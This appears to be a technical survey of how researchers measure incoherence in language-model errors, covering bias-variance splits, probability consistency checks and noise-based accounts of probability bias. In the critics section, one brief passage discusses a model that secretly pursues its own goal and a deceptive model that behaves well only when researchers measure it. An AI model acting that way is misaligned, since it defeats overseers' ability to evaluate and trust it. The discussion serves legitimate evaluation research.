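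The same formula also predicts an increase on easy questions, but error-incoherence fell. It can fall if the remaining errors are on a few questions that the model always gets wrong. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to 5 of 100 easy questions, and gives one particular wrong answer to each of the others in 10% of runs. Its error-incoherence is 0.59. If a larger model still fails the same 5 questions but makes the other mistakes in only 1% of runs, its error-incoherence is 0.16. The 5 repeated failures might reflect a shared misconception, or the answer key might be wrong. Hägele and colleagues assumed that the keys contained no errors, so a model that consistently gave the true answer to a question with a faulty key would look purely biased.

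Lower accuracy alone cannot explain why error-incoherence increases with reasoning length. Models were less accurate on questions that took more reasoning, and under the formula, lower accuracy on a single question should reduce error-incoherence. Across a group of questions, however, error-incoherence also depends on how the errors are distributed. If a model always fails 10 of 100 short-reasoning questions in the same way, error-incoherence is 0. If it makes the same mistake on half its attempts at each of 100 long-reasoning questions, error-incoherence is 0.5. The trend may therefore mainly reflect longer reasoning on questions where a model gives different answers on repeated attempts.

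On SWE-bench, the measure cannot detect clustering. Each automatic test has two outcomes, pass or fail, so the error-incoherence for one test is always 1 − e, where e is the share of runs that fail it. Two attempts that fail a test because of the same bug count the same as two that fail for unrelated reasons. The increase in error-incoherence with the number of actions means a larger share of the failures were on tests the model sometimes passed.

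The comparison of short and long runs is stronger evidence, since it holds the question fixed and average accuracy hardly differed. But it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the variation, because a model may reason for longer on runs where it is undecided. Varying the reasoning budget comes closer to an experiment on length, and those results point slightly the other way. However, companies don't publish how the budget settings work, and the settings may change more than length.

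### Averaging as a test for noise

If an error is noise, averaging many answers should remove it. Suppose an investigator averages the lists of 0s and 1s from k independent runs, and repeats this many times with new runs. In the Brier version, the squared bias stays the same and the variance falls to 1/k of its single-run value. For Model D, averaging four runs reduces the variance from 0.48 to 0.12 and the total error from 1.2 to 0.84. Averaging more runs brings the total error closer to the squared bias of 0.72, but never below it.

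Hägele and colleagues tested this with 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, in groups of up to 32. The variance fell as 1/k, where k is the group size, and the Brier bias did not change. Independent runs are mathematically guaranteed to give these results, so they mainly confirm that the runs were independent. An investigator learns about the model from how much error remains at the largest group size.

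Voting differs from averaging, so an investigator cannot tell from the squared bias whether voting will help. A vote over many runs would almost certainly correct Model E, despite its squared bias of 0.48, but would raise Model D's error from 1.2 to 2.

The KL version of the test is also harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues show that ordinary averaging of probabilities can raise or lower the KL bias. For the model that alternates between 0.9 and 0.5, averaging many runs moves the prediction from the geometric mean of 0.75 to 0.7, so the bias rises from 0.29 to 0.36. For one that alternates between 0.5 and 0.1, the prediction moves from 0.25 to 0.3, so the bias falls. Hägele and colleagues saw a slight fall in the KL bias and attributed it to the small number they add to avoid infinities, but the averaging may have contributed. The Brier version is therefore the better choice when using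 averaging to test for noise.

Some tasks do not allow averaging. An agent that has deleted a file cannot always undo the deletion and try again, so errors that would cancel out across repeated answers to an exam question may do lasting damage.

### Critics and replies

In a LessWrong post criticising the study, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that error-incoherence ignores the size of the error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score close to 1 although it hardly ever fails, and a broken model that always gives the same output would count as perfectly coherent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, accepted the point about the broken model. He replied that the measure is meant to describe what failures look like when they happen, and that developers work hard to reduce total error but not to change how it divides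 into bias and variance. This defence is reasonable, but it means anyone who reports error-incoherence should also report total error.

RobertM also argues that the experiments have little bearing on goals. He says a small model that misses the target in the imitation task lacks the ability to hit it, which is different from pursuing another goal. Sohl-Dickstein said he was unsure what this distinction meant. He thinks a model that secretly pursued its own goal would be measured as biased, because it would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted. He also expects trends measured in small systems to predict the behaviour of advanced ones better than thought experiments do. RobertM's answer to another commenter suggests a problem with this, since a deceptive model might behave well whenever researchers were measuring it. On exam questions, repeatedly choosing the same wrong letter is better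 evidence of a misconception than of a goal.

Another objection is that the link with reasoning length is trivial, because harder tasks lead to more mistakes. A commenter on RobertM's post argues that variance should then grow while consistent misalignment stays the same. But mistakes on hard questions can be consistent too, as Model D's are, so more mistakes don't necessarily mean more variance. A second critic argues that on some questions, a short argument may be plausible for only one or two options, while longer arguments can be plausible for several. Longer runs would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering. Sohl-Dickstein called the link with length extremely robust, but that doesn't show what causes it.

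The two sides also disagreed about how model size affects error-incoherence. RobertM pointed out that in most of the experiments, it stayed the same or fell as models grew. Sohl-Dickstein answered that the trend depends on how one weighs the experiments, since two of the three settings showed a clear increase. Those two were the imitation task and a survey in which one small group of people ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by how consistently they pursue goals. The survey measures opinions, so it adds little to what the tests of language models show. After the criticism, Hägele and colleagues revised their blog post to describe the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent.

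### Different causes behind the same split

Bias and variance describe patterns in a model's answers, and several mechanisms can produce each pattern. Models A and C both have an error-incoherence of 0.3, but only Model A's wrong answer is common among people. If the puzzle were multiple-choice, the two models would have the same bias and the same variance. A stable error may therefore come from a heuristic or from processing that people do not share. Noise that shifts the average answer in one direction also counts as bias.

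High variance is just as ambiguous. If Model A improved until it gave the tempting answer in only one run out of ten, its error-incoherence would be 0.9, but every remaining error would be the one the halving shortcut predicts. The runs would differ in whether the model used the shortcut.

Errors on longer tasks have more possible causes. The LessWrong post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that an agent may lose track of an early instruction, fail to look for information it needs, or have everything it needs and still weigh it wrongly. The post suggests repeating the important information just before the decision. If that fixes the error, the agent had probably lost track of the information. If it doesn't, the investigator can give the agent an explicit way to ask for more. The post predicts that these two changes would fix most failures, but reports no experiment.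 In both tests, the investigator looks for a cause by changing the conditions and seeing whether the error goes away, which isn't possible with calculations on a fixed set of answers.

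## Checking whether related probability judgments agree

Coherence checks can reveal errors even when nobody knows the correct answer. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed these checks for systems whose answers people may be unable to grade. They found a chess engine that gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions, and GPT-4 forecasts in which a later sports record was worse than an earlier one, which is impossible.

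Probabilities suit this approach because exact rules connect them. For instance, if one event implies another, it can't be more probable than the other. A forecaster who breaks these rules is exposed to a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, which philosophers call a Dutch book. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models how likely a stock's next-day return was to fall in various ranges. In one case, a model gave 40% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges, but 81.67% to the single range covering both. If each winning bet pays $1, a trader could buy the first two bets for a total of 78.33 cents and sell the third for 81.67 cents. Whenever the third bet pays out, one of the first two does too, so the trader keeps 3.34 cents whatever the stock does.

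### The law of total probability

If exactly one of several conditions z holds, the probability of an event X is

P(X) = sum over z of P(z) × P(X given z).

In other words, it is the average of X's probabilities under each condition, weighted by how likely each condition is.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gives an example about a fictional textile plant that may close by the end of the year. A newspaper reports that it will stay open. Every source in the story is either careful, and right 85% of the time, or careless, and right 55% of the time. Given all the evidence in the prompt, the newspaper has a 25.8% chance of being careful. The plant's chance of closing is 11.4% if the newspaper is careful and 37.4% if it is careless. The overall chance is therefore

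0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.029 + 0.278 = 0.307.

To test a model, an investigator asks directly for the overall chance of X, then for the probability of each condition and of X under each condition. With two conditions, that makes five questions. If the model answers the other four correctly but puts the overall chance at 40%, its answers conflict.

Each question needs a separate call, because a model can make new answers fit earlier ones that are in its context. When Andrews and Sarkar asked the open model GPT-OSS-120B for the probabilities of all 14 events in one query, its inconsistencies almost disappeared. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that stronger models were mostly coherent within one conversation, but their answers from different conversations often broke the rules of probability. However, noise alone can make answers from separate calls disagree.

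### Subtracting the noise

Potash measures disagreement in log-odds, which are ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. The residual is

r = log-odds of the direct answer − log-odds of the answer implied by the parts.

For the model that answers 40% when its parts imply 30.7%, r = −0.405 − (−0.814) ≈ 0.41. Going from 1% to 2% is about as large a change on this scale as going from 33% to 50%, because both roughly double the odds. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is a gap of about 2.5 percentage points. Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so Potash replaces anything below 1% with 1% and anything above 99% with 99%.

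To separate noise from lasting disagreement, he asks some of the questions in three wordings: "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Suppose two imaginary models produce these residuals:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model F | 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 | −0.2, −0.4, −0.3 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.30 |
| Model G | 0.6, −0.1, 0.1 | −0.5, 0.3, −0.1 | 0.1, −0.5, 0.4 | 0.30 |

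The models' residuals have the same average size, ignoring sign. But Model F's residuals barely change with the wording, while Model G's change sign.

We first estimate the noise variance. For each question, we calculate the variance of the three residuals, dividing by 2 (one less than the number of residuals), and then average over the questions. This gives 0.01 for Model F and 0.167 for Model G. The square root is the rewording noise, which is 0.10 for Model F and 0.41 for Model G.

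The second step is to average the three residuals for each question. Model F's averages are 0.4, −0.3 and 0.2, and Model G's are 0.2, −0.1 and 0. An average of three still contains noise, with a third of the original variance, so we subtract that:

persistent residual² = mean of the squared averages − noise variance/3.

For Model F, this is 0.097 − 0.003 = 0.093 (calculated before rounding), so the persistent residual is 0.31. For Model G, 0.017 − 0.056 is negative, so the persistent residual counts as zero. Model G's averages are no larger than noise would produce.

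The persistent residual has two parts:

persistent residual² = lean² + spread².

The lean is the average signed residual, and the spread is how much the underlying residuals differ between questions. Model F has a lean of 0.10 and a spread of 0.29. Its direct answers are higher than the values implied by its own component judgments for some questions and lower for others, so subtracting a fixed amount from every answer would barely help.

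### Results for seven models

Potash gave seven models the same 1,590 prompts. Besides stories about unreliable sources, the prompts included equipment faults to diagnose from inspection logs, tables of counts, and claims that are true only if several smaller claims are all true. The last group came from HoVer, a fact-checking test set, with invented names so that models could not rely on memory. Some versions of the prompts stated every number, while others used words such as "usually". Potash knew the true probability in every case, so he could measure accuracy separately from consistency.

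| Model | Mean residual | Rewording noise | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0 to 0.14) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0 to 0.32) | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 4,400 |
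| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0 to 0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 1,100 |

(The mean residual ignores signs and uses only the first wording. The persistent residual gives more weight to large gaps, so it can be higher, as it is for DeepSeek, which was nearly exact on most questions and far off on a few.)

The two most coherent models were off by less than two percentage points on average. GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual and similar noise, but GLM's residuals mostly scatter around zero, like Model G's, while Gemini's tend to stay on one side of zero for a given question. Averaging over wordings should therefore help GLM more. However, the two intervals overlap widely, so although the data show that Gemini has some persistent disagreement, they don't show that it has more than GLM.

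The intervals are wide because only 57 of the items that test the law came in three wordings, which gave 83 sets of three residuals. The method also tends to overestimate a persistent residual when its true value is near zero, because it replaces negative estimates with zero. In this preprint, Potash therefore treats an interval that excludes zero as the evidence of persistent disagreement. He ran each wording only once, so what he calls rewording noise also includes ordinary variation between runs.

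### What kind of error persists?

For every model except GLM, the lean accounts for at most a sixth of the squared persistent residual, and the rest is spread out. The lean also differs in direction between models. Direct answers were too high relative to the parts for Haiku (+0.14) and DeepSeek (+0.08), and too low for Gemini (−0.11). On HoVer claims described in words, Gemini's lean reached −0.32. A person who overestimates how likely several things are to be true together would lean in the opposite direction from Gemini.

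Potash takes the lack of a common direction as a sign that the failures come from each model's training rather than from a shared heuristic. The opposite leans count against a single shortcut that always pushes answers upward, but heuristics can still produce spread. A model that ignored how common something is, as people did in the engineers and lawyers experiment, would give answers that are too high for rare things and too low for common ones. If its component judgments were correct, it would have a large spread and perhaps no lean.

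Sometimes the value of a wrong answer points to the cause of the error, which the persistent residual can't do. One Potash item gave a table of 300 batteries from two production lines. The task was to estimate what share would have kept their capacity if all of them had been charged slowly. DeepSeek's own component judgments implied the correct answer, 60.5%, but its direct answer was 67.35%, exactly the share among the batteries that really were charged slowly (132 of 196). DeepSeek had answered a simpler question than the one it was given. Most of the slowly charged batteries came from the line whose batteries held up better, so the figure is too high for the whole group. GLM made the same kind of mistake about fast charging on the same item.

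Errors like this were rare when the task was a plain calculation. On synthetic items that stated every number, no model had a mean residual above 0.055. On HoVer claims described in words, the mean residual reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Verbal descriptions alone don't explain the difference, because the same two models had mean residuals of only 0.08 and 0.11 on equipment faults described in words.

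### Residuals, accuracy and reasoning length

Larger residuals went with larger errors in every model, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Direct answers with a residual above 0.5 were 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth, in log-odds, as those with a residual of 0.1 or less. Part of this link is guaranteed, because if the direct answer and the answer from the parts are far apart, they can't both be close to the truth. A large residual is therefore a useful warning even when nobody knows the correct answer.

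This check is less useful for correcting the error. When the residual was above 0.5, the answer from the parts was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku. Across all questions, using the answer from the parts instead would have brought each model closer to the truth less than half the time.

If limited computation caused the disagreement, more reasoning should reduce it. Potash found no sign of this. The two most coherent models reasoned least, but the models also differ in many other ways, and harder questions may lead to both longer reasoning and larger residuals. So he also compared the three wordings of each question, and found that wordings that led a model to reason longer did not produce consistently smaller or larger residuals. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, and every interval included zero.

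These were natural differences in length among models that were all reasoning to some extent, so we can infer little from them about what would happen if the same model could not reason at all. *From Prompts to Posteriors* compared the same models with and without reasoning in a game of twenty questions. Turning reasoning on substantially improved how every model updated its probabilities.

### Repeating a question is not enough

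Several other studies used repeated runs to estimate noise. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text. They asked, for example, whether "neutral" was the right label for a pair of sentences, and separately whether it was not. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average. Repeating identical requests showed that noise between runs would cause a gap of only about 0.013.

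That apparently persistent disagreement may partly be sensitivity to wording. With three possible labels, "not neutral" means the same as "one of the other two", but Jev's probabilities for these two descriptions differed by 0.060 on average. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try simple rewordings. Their results for another model, Qwen3.8-27B, also depended on how they obtained the probabilities. The probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to about 0.74 on average when they read them from the model's first token, and about 1.05 when the model wrote them out.

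Andrews and Sarkar found even less variation between runs. Over five runs, 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical, so averaging them barely improved coherence. But adding "I had coffee this morning, by the way" to the prompts made the model significantly less coherent, and some other irrelevant notes had a much larger effect.

Runs vary more when a model searches the web before answering. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested such a forecasting system, based on GPT-5.1. They checked whether its probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to 1. Averaging ten runs reduced the squared gap between the total and 1 by about 41.5%. Since averaging ten independent runs removes 90% of the variance between them, that variance must have made up about 0.415/0.9 = 46% of the original squared gap. The other 54% would remain however many runs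 were averaged, although it could include sensitivity to wording.

### Consistency checks for forecasters

Forecasting is a natural use for these tests because the truth may not be known for years. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed ten checks, including the law of total probability. They score each failure by the profit a trader could guarantee in a simulated market. If a forecaster gives an event a probability p and its opposite q, the profit is

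−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

This is zero when p + q = 1. For p = 0.5 and q = 0.6 it is about 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failure.

On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of the checks on opposites and 56% of the checks that only reworded a question. A forecaster that gives different answers to the same question will often fail the other checks too, so the 58% is weak evidence of a problem with negation. The failure rate on rewording checks provides a baseline for judging the failure rates on the other checks.

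More coherent models tend to be more accurate, but the strength of the link depends on the check. Failures on the check that P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B) had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For the law of total probability, the correlations were only 0.20 and −0.11. Paleka and colleagues note that part of any such link arises because better models are better at both. Among the 15 more recent models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, incoherence varied about a hundredfold and forecasting error by only about 10%, but ranking the models by incoherence gave a very similar order to ranking them by forecasting error.

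Still, a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the checks on opposites, rewordings and total probability. Forcing a model's answers to agree may not make them much more accurate. Yuan and colleagues describe a forecaster that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Setting both to 45% removes the contradiction, but if the true chances are 40% and 30%, it also makes the correct first answer wrong. In their tests, adjusting the numbers in this way reduced forecasting error by only 2.8%, while a second model that also read the reasoning behind the forecasts reduced it by 9.3%.

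Improvement on one check may not carry over to others. In the 2025 paper *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, training a small Qwen model to forecast reduced its consistency violations by 15% overall but increased those involving an event and its opposite by 46%.

### Do models learn from examples as probability theory requires?

A model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. Some researchers have suggested that this approximates Bayesian inference, in which a reasoner starts with expectations and revises them by the rules of probability. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested one consequence of this idea, the martingale property. If a model generates more data from its own predictions, that data should not change its predictions on average, because it contains no new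 information.

Suppose a coin has landed heads in 7 of 10 flips. A Bayesian who began with no preference among the possible biases would give heads a probability of (7 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 2/3 on the next flip. If that flip is heads, the probability for the one after rises to 9/13. If it is tails, it falls to 8/13. The average is

2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 2/3,

so imagining the next flip changes nothing on average. This is the law of total probability again, with the imagined flip as the condition.

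Falck and colleagues tested models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and two open models by showing them 50 simulated coin flips and having them generate more. When the models generated 25 flips, the results mostly fell within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they generated 100, the results fell outside that range more often. In a harder test with numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models was not Bayesian.

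As the researchers recognise, the longer sequences are weaker evidence than they seem, because occasional slips accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of losing track at each flip would do so at least once in 22% of 25-flip sequences and 63% of 100-flip ones. Passing the test also proves little, because a model that always gave heads a probability of 50%, whatever it had seen, would pass.

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same idea to ordinary questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered a multiple-choice question many times in a single sequence, so it could see its previous answers. Its average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. This makes the failure look temporary, at least in this setting. But a model that chose each option in proportion to how often it had already appeared would also be stable, even if its early answers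 were wrong.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for predictable changes of opinion during reasoning. Another model estimated how confident each stage of the reasoning sounded. The score is the slope of a line that predicts the change in confidence from the starting level. With a slope of 0.1, a model that starts at 80% moves 6 percentage points further upward, on average, than one that starts at 20%. A Bayesian's slope should be zero. With chain of thought, the models' slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and instructions, so models tended to become more committed to their initial views. On forecasting questions, steeper slopes were associated with less accurate predictions.

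Random errors in the starting estimates are unlikely to explain these positive slopes. If an estimate is too high by chance, the next one will usually be lower, so such errors would make the slope negative and hide the effect.

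## How noise alone can produce a systematic bias

Averaging many answers removes noise only if the noise pushes them up as much as down. Noise in probability estimates doesn't always do this, because the estimates can't go below 0% or above 100%. A mistake about an event that never happens can only raise the estimate, and a mistake about one that always happens can only lower it. Noise can therefore pull a model's average answers toward 50%, so this pattern alone does not show that the model uses a heuristic.

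### How misreading pushes estimates toward the middle

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, worked this out for people. Suppose someone estimates the chance of rain by going through remembered days and counting the wet ones. Each memory has a mark for rain or no rain, and each time the person reads a mark there is a small chance d of getting it wrong. If it rained on a share p of the days, the person correctly counts (1 − d)p and adds d(1 − p) by mistake. The average estimate is

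(1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = (1 − 2d)p + d.

With d = 0.1, a true probability of 5% produces an average estimate of 14%, 95% produces 86%, and 50% stays the same. Collecting more estimates doesn't help, because their average settles on 14% rather than 5%. The gap therefore counts as bias, even though its cause is random.

Psychologists call this account probability theory plus noise. It explains why people tend to avoid extreme probabilities and why their estimates for separate possibilities add up to more than their estimate for the whole group. If someone judges n mutually exclusive causes of death one at a time, the total exceeds their estimate for "any of these causes" by (n − 1)d on average. With four causes and d = 0.1, the excess is 30 percentage points. But for an event and its opposite, the two errors cancel and the total is 100% on average, as it usually is with people's estimates.

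### Sums in which the bias cancels

Costello and Watts tested the account with probability identities, which are sums that must equal zero if the judgments are coherent. One is

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

Each estimate equals its true value times (1 − 2d), plus d. The true values cancel because they satisfy the identity, and the four d's cancel because two are added and two subtracted. People's estimates should therefore satisfy the identity on average, even if all four are biased.

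Other identities have an extra positive term. For P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B), the average is

(1 − 2d) × 0 + d + d − d = d.

In two experiments, Costello and Watts found that people's averages were close to zero for identities where the d's cancel, and close to the same value across a series of identities where one d is left over. They argue that heuristics are unlikely to produce this, because the separate biases would have to be exactly the right size to cancel.

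This is good evidence that people's estimates start from roughly coherent probabilities. But any process that pulls every estimate toward 50% by the same proportion would give the same result, even one that isn't noise.

### The Bayesian Sampler

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose a different cause for the same pull. In their account, a person remembers or imagines a few cases and then adjusts the result, because small samples tend to be misleadingly extreme. For example, someone who has seen only one throw at a coconut, and saw it succeed, should not conclude that every throw will.

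The adjustment adds β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures to a sample of N cases. If S of the real cases are successes, the estimate is (S + β)/(N + 2β). With β = 1, one success in one throw gives 2/3 instead of 100%. Over many samples, the mean and variance are

mean = Np/(N + 2β) + β/(N + 2β)

variance = Np(1 − p)/(N + 2β)².

The mean is the same as in the noise model if d = β/(N + 2β). With N = 10 and β = 1, d is 1/12, or about 8.3%. Suppose the true probabilities of A, "B and not A" and "A or B" are 30%, 20% and 50%. Both models change these to 1/3, 1/4 and 1/2 on average, so the identity gives

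1/3 + 1/4 − 1/2 = 1/12.

In general, the Bayesian Sampler's formula for the average estimate has β/(N + 2β) where the noise model's has d. Averages of such estimates therefore can't distinguish the two models, however many estimates are collected, even though the noise model treats the pull as an error and the Bayesian Sampler treats it as a sensible correction. The correction makes judgments less coherent, but more accurate on average if the prior assumption behind it is reasonable.

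Both accounts can also explain the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate "A and B" as more probable than B alone. Suppose B has a probability of 5% and "A and B" has a probability of 4%. If a person samples ten cases for B but only five for the harder combined question, their estimates average 12.5% for B and 17.1% for "A and B". The averages are the same if the person instead misreads cases more often on the combined question, with d = 1/7 rather than 1/12.

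Crupi and Tentori (2016) dispute that noise can explain so many human biases without heuristics. They point to cases where people judge someone with trait A more likely to have trait C than trait B, but also rate "A and B" as more probable than "A and C". Pulling every answer toward 50% by the same proportion can't reverse the order. According to Zhu and colleagues, the noise model can reproduce the reversal with suitable settings, but the basic Bayesian Sampler cannot.

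### Simple habits with the same averages

A heuristic can produce the same averages too. Suppose a model has coherent probabilities but always moves its answer one-sixth of the way toward 50%. Its average is (5/6)p + 1/12, exactly as above. So is the average for a model that reports its true estimate five times out of six and says "50%" the rest of the time. The four cases differ only in how much the answers vary:

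| True probability | Average answer in all four cases | Spread: misreading | Spread: Bayesian Sampler | Spread: sometimes says 50% | Spread: always hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.3% | 8.7 | 0 | 18.6 | 0 |
| 10% | 16.7% | 11.8 | 7.9 | 14.9 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 15.8 | 13.2 | 0 | 0 |

(The spread is the standard deviation in percentage points. The misreading column assumes ten randomly drawn memories.)

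### What the variance can show

Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, turned these differences into a test. The investigator asks about many events several times each, and plots the variance of the answers to each question against their mean, q. With misreading, the curve is

variance = q(1 − q)/N.

This is an upside-down U that touches zero at both ends of the scale. For the Bayesian Sampler, it is

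variance = q(1 − q)/N − d(1 − d)/N.

The second curve is lower and reaches zero before the ends of the scale. When an event has a probability of zero, misreading raises the average estimate but also makes the estimates vary. In the Bayesian Sampler, no sample contains a success, so the adjustment raises every estimate by the same amount and the variance is zero. If we fit a straight line to variance against q(1 − q), the intercept should be zero under misreading and negative under the Bayesian Sampler. A fixed rule with ordinary random error added gives a roughly flat line with a positive intercept.

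The intercept was negative in all four experiments with people, and the slopes implied samples of only about three to seven cases. Other sources of variation push the intercept up, so they are unlikely to explain a negative one. But most individual participants' intercepts were not statistically significant, with only three answers per question. A language model can answer each question a hundred times, which would make the test much more sensitive.

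The test also depends on the noise model. In Costello and Watts's original version, the person reads every stored memory, so only the misreadings vary. The variance is then the same for every event, and the curve is flat. The curve becomes an upside-down U when the person also draws a random sample of memories.

### Conditional probabilities

Another test uses questions such as "If it is frosty, how likely is it to be icy?" The Bayesian Sampler treats this like any other probability and gives (1 − 2d)P(A given B) + d on average. The noise model has the person count the days marked as both icy and frosty and divide by the days marked as frosty. Misreading affects both counts, so the average is

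[(1 − 2d)²P(A and B) + d(1 − 2d)(P(A) + P(B)) + d²] / [(1 − 2d)P(B) + d].

Suppose ice and frost each occur on 10% of days, and both occur together on 8%. The true chance of ice on a frosty day is then 80%. With d = 1/12, the Bayesian Sampler gives 75% and the noise model gives 46%.

The two models also predict different results for the law of total probability. In the noise model, the errors cancel, and both the direct estimate of ice and the estimate from its parts average 16.7%. In the Bayesian Sampler, the direct estimate averages 16.7% but the parts imply 21.0%. This gap is a residual of −0.28 on the log-odds scale, and averaging over rewordings would not remove it. A persistent residual like those Potash measured could therefore come from a general-purpose adjustment for small samples.

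Zhu and colleagues asked 59 people about icy and frosty weather, and about "normal" and "typical" weather, and looked at four versions of the law of total probability for each pair. Seven of the eight averages differed from zero in the direction the Bayesian Sampler predicts, and this model gave the best fit for 40 of the 59 people. For less closely related events, such as cold and rainy weather, the same identities could not distinguish between the models.

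Even clear results would count against only one version of the noise model. Zhu and colleagues point out that a person might instead recall only frosty days and then misread some of those days' marks for ice. The noise model would then match the Bayesian Sampler on every average, so only the variation between answers could distinguish the two models.

### Repeats at temperature zero

An investigator can also switch off a language model's random choice of tokens by setting the temperature to zero. If the model treats an event as impossible, with N = 10 and d = 1/12, and misreading happens through token sampling, it will answer 0% in about 42% of runs, 10% in 38%, and something higher in the rest. The average is 8.3%, but the most common answer is 0%, so the bias should disappear at temperature zero. If the bias instead came from the Bayesian Sampler or a fixed habit of hedging, the model would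 still answer 8.3%.

If a bias remains at a lower temperature, that is evidence against token sampling as its cause, but variation between wordings could still produce it. If the bias disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because the two temperature settings may not measure the same process. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) warns that lowering the temperature can change a model's behaviour and create bias of its own.

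Some models' answers hardly vary at any temperature. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) describes a model whose sentence ratings stayed highly stable from temperature 0 to 2, with 20 answers per item at each setting. The model put nearly all of its probability on a single answer, so random sampling could change little. An investigator would learn little from such a model's variance curve and would have to vary the wording instead.

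### The first test on language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, applied the identities and the variance curve to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 2, all now several generations old. They used 24 pairs of events. Half were about the weather, such as rain and cold on a random day in England, and half were mainly about politics, the economy and technology, such as whether Britain and Greece would have left the EU by 2025. The models judged each event and several combinations in separate prompts, once at temperature 0 and five times at temperature 1.

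The results resembled those for people. Identities with equal numbers of positive and negative terms came out near zero, those with one extra positive term came out above zero, and those with two extra came out higher still. The larger models deviated less. The variance of repeated answers followed an upside-down U and was lower for the larger models.

Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that these results don't distinguish the noise model from the Bayesian Sampler. They did not ask about conditional probabilities, and five answers give only a rough estimate of variance, with a typical error of about 70% of the true variance for bell-shaped data. The upside-down U is weak evidence by itself, because answers that average close to 0% or 100% have little room to vary.

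They prefer the Bayesian account because of how language models learn. Under certain assumptions, we can write a model's prediction as an average over possible underlying probabilities θ, weighted by how well each one fits the prompt:

P(answer given prompt) = ∫ P(answer given θ) P(θ given prompt) dθ.

This has the same form as the Bayesian Sampler's calculation. One assumption is that the order of the data doesn't matter, which Zhu and Griffiths admit may not hold for individual tokens. More seriously, Bayesian inference alone does not produce these deviations. Zhu and colleagues show that if a person's prior assumptions about related events were consistent with each other, all the identities would average zero. The deviations arise because the Bayesian Sampler applies the same simple prior to every question, and the formula above does not imply that language models do this. Falck and colleagues'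 coin-flip tests are also evidence that language models are not Bayesian in general.

A model that simply answers 50% to every question also produces the pattern in the identities. It scores 0 on the balanced identities, 0.5 on those with one extra positive term and 1 on those with two. Its answers would never vary, so asking the same questions repeatedly can rule it out. Repetition is less effective at ruling out a model whose answers shift partway toward 50% and also vary for some other reason. An investigator should check that a model's answers follow the true probabilities before drawing conclusions from the identities.

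### Newer models

Later studies have tested parts of this pattern on newer models. Li and colleagues found the closest match in Jev, the model that returns probabilities instead of text. When three labels covered every possibility, the total of Jev's separate probabilities for them differed from 1 by 0.141 on average, more than twice the gap for a statement and its negation. The noise model predicts a larger gap for three options than for two if the total is above 1. It also predicts that the probability of one label and the probability of "one of the other two" add up to 1 on average, and Jev's average total was off by only 0.004.

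But Jev's answers barely changed between identical requests. Misreading could explain the gap only if each answer averaged a very large number of samples, which would cancel the random part but leave the pull toward the middle. A fixed adjustment is a simpler explanation. Li and colleagues also point out that the larger gap for three options fits support theory, which says that people's probability judgments depend on how a possibility is described.

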